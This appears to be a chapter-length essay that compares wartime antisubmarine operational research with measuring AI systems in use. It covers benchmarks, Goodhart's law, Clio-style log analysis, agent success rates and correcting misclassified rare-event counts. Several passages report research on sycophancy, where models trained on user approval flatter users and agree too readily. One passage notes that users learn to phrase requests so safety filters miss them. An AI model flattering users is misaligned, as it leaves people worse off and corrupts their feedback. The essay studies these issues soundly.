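In June 1942 a few bombers with radar and searchlights began flying at night, and they caught U-boats whose crews had felt safe surfacing in the dark. The U-boats then surfaced more by day, so ordinary daytime patrols found more of them too. The Germans responded by fitting receivers that detected the British radar in time for a submarine to dive. According to Morse and Kimball, the sweep rate fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Early in 1943 the British introduced radar with a shorter wavelength, which the receivers could not detect, and by midsummer the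 sweep rate had recovered. It dropped again that autumn, when the Germans had receivers for the new wavelength.

*Offensive Search* gives monthly averages for part of this period. The last column below is the share of crossings sighted divided by the thousands of hours flown.

| Period | Patrol hours | U-boat crossings | Sightings | Sightings per 100 crossings | The same, per 1,000 patrol hours |
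|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 1942 | 3,400 | 71 | 30 | 43 | 13 |
| October 1942–January 1943 | 3,800 | 117 | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| February–July 1943 | 5,500 | 101 | 61 | 60 | 11 |

Sightings halved in the second period, although more U-boats were crossing and aircraft were flying slightly more. The fall was therefore not due to a shortage of targets. In the third period sightings quadrupled, but the last column only slightly more than tripled, because the RAF was also flying more. The average for this period covers a rise from 7 in February to 18 in June, as more aircraft received the new radar.

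The timing fits the changes in radar well, but it also fits the seasons, since the rate was high in two summers and low in the winter between them. The Navy analysts thought the German receivers were the main cause of the drop, but accepted that winter flying conditions might have contributed. The size of the drop supports their view, though monthly totals cannot completely separate the two effects.

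Some people who use AI systems also adapt to being measured. Suppose a company's filter blocks 1,000 requests for dangerous information in one week and 200 in a week a few months later. Fewer people may be asking, or they may have learned to phrase their requests so that the filter misses them. The RAF could distinguish between similar possibilities because it had an estimate of U-boat crossings that did not depend on sightings. The company needs an estimate that does not depend on what the filter blocks, for example from a close reading of a random sample of the requests it allowed.

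Ordinary users adapt without meaning any harm. People who find that a chatbot is bad at arithmetic may stop asking it to do arithmetic. The chatbot's recorded failure rate then falls even if the model has not improved.

### A benchmark in place of the theoretical rate

A language model has no equivalent of 2 × *R* × *v*, but a benchmark score can sometimes be used instead, because it measures the model with clear instructions and working tools.

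Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the programming tasks in a benchmark and 40 percent of the tasks that a company's programmers give it. The failure rate in use is four times as high, a gap of more than a hemibel (a factor of about three). An analyst could sort the failures by team, programming language and length of request. If most failures came from teams that had not connected the model to their test programs, the company could connect it for those teams and measure again.

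This works only if the benchmark tasks resemble the real ones. The programmers may be asking for harder things, or may not know exactly what they want. To find out, the analyst can take a random sample of the programmers' own requests, supply the missing information and run them under controlled conditions. If the model still fails 30 percent of them, most of the gap comes from the difference between the tasks. Better tools and instructions could then reduce the failure rate from 40 percent to about 30 percent at most, not to the benchmark's 10 percent.

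Morse and Kimball noted that an operational sweep rate could also exceed the theoretical one if the submarines gathered in one part of the area and the aircraft concentrated their search there. Users who give a model only the tasks it does well can likewise get better results than its benchmark score suggests.

Wartime analysts sometimes doubted the theoretical figure itself. *Offensive Search* reports that when ships hunted for a submarine they had recently lost, each ship's sweep rate was about 5 square miles per hour, compared with an earlier estimate of 10 to 12. The U-boats might have been especially careful, or noise from explosions might have interfered with the sonar. But the estimate also assumed that a ship would detect every submarine at very short range, which might have been too optimistic. Similarly, when an AI system's results in use differ from its benchmark results, the benchmark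 figure may be wrong.

### Choosing what to measure

A well-constructed rate is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. The study of guns on merchant ships turned on this point, and Morse and Kimball found it harder still to compare operations with different immediate aims. In late 1942, Coastal Command could use its aircraft to escort convoys, patrol the Bay of Biscay or bomb U-boat bases. The analysts converted the results into ships saved per hundred flights:

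| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Protecting convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys, threatened or not | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

A commander who counted only U-boats sunk would have missed most of the value of protecting convoys. But comparing flights by the number of ships they saved required assumptions. A hundred Biscay flights sank about half a U-boat, and the analysts had to estimate how many ships a U-boat would otherwise have sunk. One method gave six and another gave eight. The benefit of sinking U-boats also depended on how long the war would last. In a hypothetical case in *Offensive Search*, an air offensive reduces the average number of enemy submarines by about 10 percent if the war lasts six months and about 40 percent if it lasts 30.

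Possible measures of an AI system's success include user approval, task completion and downstream benefit, meaning whether people are better off afterward. Suppose a customer-service chatbot has 1,000 conversations. Customers rate 900 of them as good, the company closes 800 as resolved, and a week later 600 customers no longer have the problem. The chatbot's success rate could be 90, 80 or 60 percent, depending on which measure is used.

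The clearest evidence that users may prefer answers that don't benefit them comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In its experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the model more, although the answers made them less willing to act considerately toward others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled systems, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in the study's sycophantic condition reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

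More flattery does not always bring more approval, and users seem to dislike bluntness more reliably than they enjoy flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people gave the ordinary version of an AI an average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for a version with an objective manner. The ordinary version also scored higher than the two sycophantic versions.

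Records of real use also give reason to doubt approval ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that had the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs, and found that these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Still, if users had noticed the problem and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

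Task completion is also a flawed measure. When a model recognizes that it lacks the information to answer and passes the question to a person, a simple completion rate counts this as a failure, and so favors a model that guesses. Pan and colleagues argue that it should count as a success. They also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. Most users would be less strict, but the rule makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model will be right next time.

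### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People who are rewarded for raising a number may find ways to do so that don't serve its original purpose.

The American body counts of the Vietnam War are a notorious example. The war had no stable front line whose movement could show progress, so commanders counted enemy dead. Officers knew that high counts would help their careers, so they had a reason to exaggerate and to report dead civilians as enemy fighters. Even an accurate count would have been a poor guide to who was winning, because North Vietnam kept replacing its losses and was willing to continue.

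Morse and Kimball had recommended a similar number, the exchange rate, which is enemy losses divided by one's own. For American fighter planes in the Pacific, it was about ten. The exchange rate was a reasonable measure of air combat, where destroying enemy aircraft was much of the aim. In Vietnam, the aim was to preserve a government in the South, and the United States could kill many more soldiers than it lost without achieving that.

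AI developers create a similar risk when they train models on user ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes the incentive this creates. If people prefer flattering answers, training for approval will favor flattery. Approval could then rise while users become worse off, and the developer's main chart would show only the rise in approval. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping a separate measure that isn't used in training or to set bonuses, such as whether the customer's problem is still solved a week later. If approval rises and this measure does not, the developer should suspect that the ratings have become less meaningful.

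### When records of use support a comparison

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* sets out what an analyst must establish before using operational records to say that one AI system performs better than another. It calls these requirements an "evaluation contract", and there are five:

1. The recorded event represents the capability in question. In California, companies testing self-driving cars have reported each disengagement of the automated system. Fewer disengagements may mean a safer car, but someone has to show that they do.
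2. The records include exposure. Federal crash reports do not adjust for miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road may have more crashes without being more dangerous.
3. The conditions of use match the claim. A good record in one city's weather and traffic does not establish that a car would do well in another's.
4. The systems under comparison capture events in the same way. A company with better sensors may report more minor crashes, and several reports may describe the same crash.
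5. Outsiders know who held the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they were.

Wartime analysts met several of these conditions almost by default. Coastal Command was not comparing itself with a competitor and had little reason to define a sighting in a flattering way. AI companies often want to show that their product is better than someone else's, which demands more of the same kind of record.

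A study of Waymo's driverless cars came closer to meeting the conditions than the public reports do. It had a denominator, because it compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers, but the result still depends on whether those benchmarks covered similar roads and driving conditions. The study was possible only with Waymo's involvement, since outsiders did not have the mileage records, but that involvement is also a reason to want independent replication. Showing a difference in the rarest and most severe crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

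*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues for the five conditions and illustrates them with only one industry. It does not estimate how much error each mismatch causes or settle how well the contract would transfer to other kinds of AI. Chatbots are probably a harder case than cars, because a mile is the same length for every manufacturer, while one company's average conversation may be three times as long as another's.

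Each record should also identify the version in use because, as Pan and colleagues point out, evidence about a system's reliability goes out of date when its model, reference documents or tools change. Companies need to decide on such details before release. If they keep only the failures and discard the ordinary conversations, they may be unable to recover the denominator later.

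## Records of conversations and agent work

The log of a chatbot conversation contains every word the user and the model exchanged. Coastal Command's analysts had less complete records because they relied on what crews reported after landing. But conversation logs are hard to use because people send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and some contain private details about illnesses, debts or unannounced business plans.

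*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described a tool that avoids both problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built it so that a language model reads the conversations and analysts see only summaries of large groups of them. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and several other companies have built similar ones.

### How a log study works

A study with Clio goes through seven steps.

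1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a chosen product and period.
2. A model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details. Ordinary software counts things that need no judgment, such as the number of messages.
3. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard procedure called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters.
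4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a description of a small group might identify someone.
5. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. A further check by a model removes clusters whose summaries still contain any.
6. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, in a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.
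7. Analysts study the titles, summaries and counts, and may publish them.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the process on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. If it did equally well on a million real conversations, it would put 60,000 in the wrong category. Random sampling error would matter much less in a sample of that size, rarely moving a category's share from 10 percent to even 10.1. A bigger sample would therefore hardly improve the figures, but analysts can partly correct for a classifier's errors if they know how often it makes them.

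### What people ask for

The simplest log studies measure topics. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations with the free and Pro versions of Claude. Web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10 percent of them, and writing, research and education for 6 to 10 percent each. Topics also varied by language. For example, conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than average to be about care for the elderly.

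The researchers also examined two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat. Coding made up 15 to 25 percent of conversations in all three sets, but the other uses differed. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS contained more conversations in which people tested what a model could do. Someone relying only on the public collections would have been misled about what Claude's users wanted.

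Anthropic soon used Clio to study the use of AI for work. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the first edition of the company's Economic Index began with about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work. A single week cannot show how use changes through the year, but Anthropic planned to repeat the study every six months. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that work-related requests fell at weekends.

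A study by the economist David Deming and others estimated that about 10 percent of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025 (reported in the Harvard Gazette, 2025). The platform handled 2.6 billion messages a day, nearly half of them from people aged 18 to 25. The study excluded minors, so it does not show how much younger teenagers used ChatGPT.

Figures like these measure exposure, or how much a system is used, which public counts of AI failures usually omit. At 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen 2,600 times a day. But exposure and topics, like a squadron's flying hours, don't measure success. A company could have millions of conversations about tax without knowing how much of the advice was right.

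Most of these studies were meant to inform economists, policymakers and the public, and did not lead to a specific change in a product. Developers can probably use them most directly to decide what to test. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that evidence from real use could shape later tests before release. For example, if a tenth of users are building apps, a benchmark without app development misses an important use.

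### Decisions about misuse

Log analysis has had clearer practical results in the search for misuse. Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio with weaker privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, and a few authorized employees can trace its results back to individual accounts.

In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were acting together and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude. These patterns would have been hard to find by reviewing conversations one at a time.

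Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer. Its staff had tested the model for dangers beforehand but did not expect to have thought of them all, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer. They used the results to refine their safety measures and act against some accounts. Blackett had recommended similar monitoring of new weapons in use.

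Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about American politics. Much of the use was harmless, such as explaining how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, including writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

A third use was to find mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71.

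The disagreements were more useful than the average. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain a lot of personal information. They had also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

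This comparison treats the Claude model's ratings as correct. The researchers found those ratings reliable, but the comparison would miss any kind of harm that both the model and the classifiers overlooked. To complete the wartime cycle, Anthropic would also have to improve the classifiers and measure their errors again, preferably with some human judgments as a check.

Clio can find common patterns, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that it cannot prove a behavior is absent and is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Antisubmarine patrols could not prove absence either, because an empty sea looked the same from the air as one with a submerged U-boat.

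### From topics to behavior

Judging how people and models behave is harder than identifying a topic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives the best account of the difficulties. It describes a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. METR's conversations were sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

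The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may make users more positive, but cheerful users may also draw warmer replies. An experiment that varied Claude's manner at random could separate the two explanations.

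To measure how much time Claude Code saved, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI to how long they actually took. Newer models appeared to save more time. METR also checked the estimates against developers' known completion times from a separate study and found that the two were correlated. This valuable check resembles Butt's comparison of photographs with bomber crews' reports. But correlated estimates can still all be too high, so the check supports a ranking of models better than it supports any particular number of hours.

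The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives several reasons for caution about such findings. The published accuracy figures for Clio apply only to topics. When Anthropic published them, nobody had validated the tool's judgments of users' emotions or the model's behavior. The Stanford result depends on how well Claude identifies consequential tasks, and a test on topics does not measure that.

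The model also answers questions when a conversation gives it no basis for an answer. In Anthropic's example, the question is about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might classify someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking it, because reading suggests a preference for sitting still. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will identify a problem in every one unless "nothing" is a permitted answer.

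Clio's cluster descriptions can make behavior sound more harmful than it is. Its instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behavior clearly, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. Claude may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common a harm is with fixed-category classifiers rather than these clusters. It recommends using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

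Two runs of the clustering program on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation can also belong to only one cluster, although about 10 percent of Claude conversations cover more than one topic. A difference in size between two clusters may therefore reflect how the program happened to divide the data.

Privacy makes all these errors harder to catch, because researchers cannot read the conversations behind a suspicious result. Anthropic's analysts rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this, since every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording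 had misled the model.

### Whether agents finish the work

Records of agents' work can come closer to measuring success, because researchers can check whether a program runs. Many studies of agents measure something else. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, to study how people direct the agent and whether those without coding experience can do so successfully. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimated that in May 2026 more than 70 percent of users of Codex, its own agent, asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. That estimate reflects what people were willing to request, whether or not Codex completed the tasks.

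OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI agent to decide whether other agents had succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had required at least one human intervention.

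A second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), counted only the tasks that agents completed without intervention. The table gives its estimates, as reported by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Kind of task | Period in 2026 | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | March | 23% |
| 2–4 hours of human work | October | 46% |
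| 4–8 hours of human work | March | 13% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1–October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1–October 18 | 25% |

The type of task made a bigger difference than the seven months did. Over that period, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not complete alone fell from 77 to 54 percent, a factor of 1.4. By type of task, the share was 21 percent for monitoring training runs and 75 percent for writing serving code, a factor of 3.6, which is more than a hemibel. A manager could therefore leave agents to watch training runs but have someone follow their work on serving code. The manager would still need to know how much each kind of failure cost, since one missed fault in a training run might waste more money than several bad pieces of code.

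The rise over time is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. In a hypothetical case where agents always completed 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30 to 47 percent if monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of the work, without any improvement in the agents. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

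The measure also depends on which tasks have a clear outcome. The September report left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. If 30 of 100 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 40 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. OpenAI changed its method for the comparison between March and October, so its September and November figures do not form a single series.

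Several other numbers in the two reports measure activity. The median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and rightly notes that running time is weak evidence of quality. An agent that runs all night without making progress also adds to the total. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

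They nevertheless valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The September report also says that posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and that OpenAI knew of no other channel run by people where those requests had gone instead. This evidence does not depend on a model's judgment or on anyone's opinion of agents. It fits OpenAI researchers' reports that agents are good at troubleshooting, but it does not show that the agents' answers were correct.

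In September OpenAI used its measurements to support its announcement that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also wants AI companies to be required to publish their progress toward AI that improves itself, for which they would need to measure the same thing. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But Anthropic counted Claude as leading a task if it completed most of it under human supervision, and weighted tasks by human working time, so its 26 percent is not comparable to OpenAI's 46 percent.

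Completing more tasks may also not speed up research overall if the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. METR examined this question at Anthropic without relying on task counts. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

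### Where the log stops

A log may show that someone thanked a chatbot for explaining how to challenge a parking fine, but not whether they sent an appeal or won it. Tamkin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of Clio, which can analyze conversations but not what people do afterward. For the same reason, *Who's in Charge?* could identify conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs much more easily than it could establish lasting harm.

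Anthropic responded by launching a survey in April 2026 that asked people how they thought AI was changing their work and opportunities. A survey can cover events that the log doesn't record, but it measures people's impressions. METR's comparison with known completion times shows why a separate record is also useful.

The published studies also leave out much of the use that matters most to businesses. Clio's original results excluded Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who used the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The 2026 trial with outside researchers excluded them too, and its Claude Code sample contained only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The June 2026 Economic Index did cover API traffic, in monthly totals. But most of what researchers know comes from people using an AI company's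 own chatbot or agent, and may not apply to a bank's customer-service system running on the same model.

### Independent evidence and the price of privacy

Companies decide which of their findings to publish. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, objects that "There is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models, dating from 2023 to 2025.

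Unlike any one company's logs, the Observatory covers several companies' models, and its researchers can check a classifier's output against the original text. But it has only about 470 conversations per model on average, many of them with models that few people still use. Volunteers may also behave differently from other users, especially if they know someone will read what they write. The Observatory is therefore useful for checking broad claims about how people use AI, but it provides only weak evidence of how any current model behaves.

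Anthropic agrees that neither public datasets nor companies' own analyses are enough. It describes the datasets as skewed toward casual use, and acknowledges that companies often choose the questions for these analyses. In its 2026 trial, outside researchers chose the questions and could publish unflattering results, and Anthropic released the same aggregate data to everyone. Anthropic still chose the three groups, ran the analyses and reviewed the output. It removed or edited clusters that described how people had evaded its safeguards. These changes affected 3 to 4.3 percent of the conversations in each study.

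Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that external researchers can typically only send inputs to a system and examine the outputs. They also recall a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that the program's errors were unfair to Black defendants, and the developer replied that the program met a different definition of fairness. Better access to records would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides had chosen different measures of fairness.

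Before releasing the trial's data, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success against a local copy of Clio, recovering medical details from up to 65 percent of the synthetic chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledges the risk but considers such an attack too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not assume a capable enough attacker, and that only formal privacy guarantees would be sufficient.

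Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This should make individuals harder to identify, but it will also remove more uncommon behavior from the published data. A study that required 50 people per cluster would omit a problem that affected 40 people in a sample of 250,000, even though at that rate the problem would affect 16,000 people among a hundred million users.

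## Estimating rare behavior with imperfect classifiers

Nobody can read a million conversations, so developers usually use a classifier to estimate how often a chatbot does something harmful. Classifiers make mistakes, and the rarer the behavior, the more those mistakes distort the count. Even a classifier that is right 99.9 percent of the time may flag ten harmless conversations for every harmful one.

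### Why most flags can be wrong

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
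|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are real, or about one in twelve. Reporting the number of flags as the number of harmful conversations would overstate the problem elevenfold. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many false flags. If a tenth of the conversations were harmful, the same classifier would produce 90,000 real flags and only 900 false ones.

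Many classifiers are much less specific than this. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions, and the models wrongly flagged between 3 and 90 percent of the harmless conversations. Harmless conversations in ordinary traffic may be easier to recognize than those in a benchmark, so the error rates could be lower in use. But even the lowest rate would have to fall by a factor of 30 to match the example.

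A classifier can agree with human reviewers on most cases and still misestimate how often a behavior occurs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts on 855 answers with a person's. The two agreed on about 87 percent, but the judge wrongly flagged 112 safe answers and missed only two unsafe ones. As a result, it rated 34 percent of the answers unsafe, compared with the person's 21 percent.

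Accuracy can also vary widely between detectors in the same study. In a blind audit for *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a person confirmed 16 percent of one detector's flags and 89 percent of another's. A company that tracks several kinds of harm therefore needs to check its classifier on each one.

### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive from the two sources of positive results:

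observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the observed rate is 0.00109, so the numerator is 0.00009 and the denominator is 0.899. The result is 0.0001, or 100 harmful conversations per million, which is correct.

But this works only because the example supplies the exact specificity. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. If the analyst believed the specificity was 99.89 percent instead of 99.9, they would expect 1,100 false flags, which is more than the total number of flags. The formula would then give −11 harmful conversations per million, which an analyst would report as zero. If the analyst believed it was 99.91 percent, the formula would give 211.

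The estimate depends much less on sensitivity. Assuming a sensitivity of 80 percent instead of 90 would raise the estimate only from 100 to about 113. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), from their work at Pinterest, where they tune their labeling model mainly to avoid false positives.

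To estimate a rare rate usefully, analysts must therefore know the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) to within a fraction of that rate. To place the answer between 50 and 150 per million, they would need to know the false-positive rate to within about 45 per million. For that precision from a random sample, they would have to check nearly two million harmless conversations by hand, about twice as many as the example contains. Even if they knew the specificity exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 170 per million.

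Validation samples are usually far smaller. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. They estimated the test's specificity from only 32 people without the virus, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10 percent. If two of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

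*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one set of films from only three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates for that set were negative. Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero, but that zero means only that false positives could explain all the flags, and it is not evidence that the behavior never occurs.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged records

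Reviewers don't need a precise estimate of the classifier's specificity if they read the flagged conversations. In the example, they could read all 1,090 and find the 90 harmful ones. If there were too many to read, they could read a random sample to estimate what share were harmful.

The reviewers should not see the classifier's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form showed the AI judge's answer, which tends to make people agree with it.

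Flagged records cannot show what the classifier missed, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged records. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, 4 of 29 unflagged records contained mistreatment. The detectors were therefore missing real cases, though the true share is very uncertain because the sample was small and the records were related.

When misses are rare, the second sample is much less informative. The 998,910 unflagged conversations in the example include 10 harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case reviewers would have spent most of their time on unflagged conversations and found nothing.

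Human errors matter too. A reviewer who wrongly marked one harmless conversation in a thousand would add about ten false cases to a sample of 10,000, so a second reviewer should check each case the first one finds.

### What finding nothing proves

When a sample contains no cases, an analyst can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. This is because an event with a true rate of *p* has a chance of about e^(−*np*) of never occurring in *n* trials, and this chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3.

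For the 10,000 unflagged conversations, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. With the 90 cases among the flagged conversations included, the million conversations could contain from 90 to about 390 harmful ones. To lower the upper bound for unflagged conversations to 10 per million, reviewers would have to read 300,000 of them without finding a case. For the same reason, it takes many miles of driving to show that driverless cars are safe.

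The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators tell companies to use the rule when a side effect appears only after a medicine goes on sale. This can make a side effect that never occurred in the trials look more common than it is.

The rule also assumes that an event would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was as well as how many patients took part. If a classifier catches only half the cases and flags none, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

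*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme example from a company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. Taken at face value, this would put the failure rate below 3 percent, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the check did not use its notes. Because the check missed every defect of this kind, no formula could have recovered the true rate from its results.

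Repeated sessions by the same user make the rule of three less reliable because they are not independent trials. Suppose an analyst reviews 3,000 conversations and finds no harmful ones. If 3,000 different people held them, the upper bound is 0.1 percent. If 100 people held 30 each, and the behavior depends mainly on what each person tends to ask, the sample is closer to 100 trials and the bound is closer to 3 percent. The right bound lies between these two figures, depending on how similar each person's conversations are. A cautious analyst can count users instead of conversations.

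When a sample does contain cases, analysts can use a more exact method. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared many pairs of reviews of 82 scientific papers. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly drew whole papers at random instead of individual pairs, so that related pairs stayed together. An analyst of chatbot logs could draw whole users in the same way. The method does not help when the sample contains no cases, because every new draw would also contain none.

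### Sampling where cases are likely

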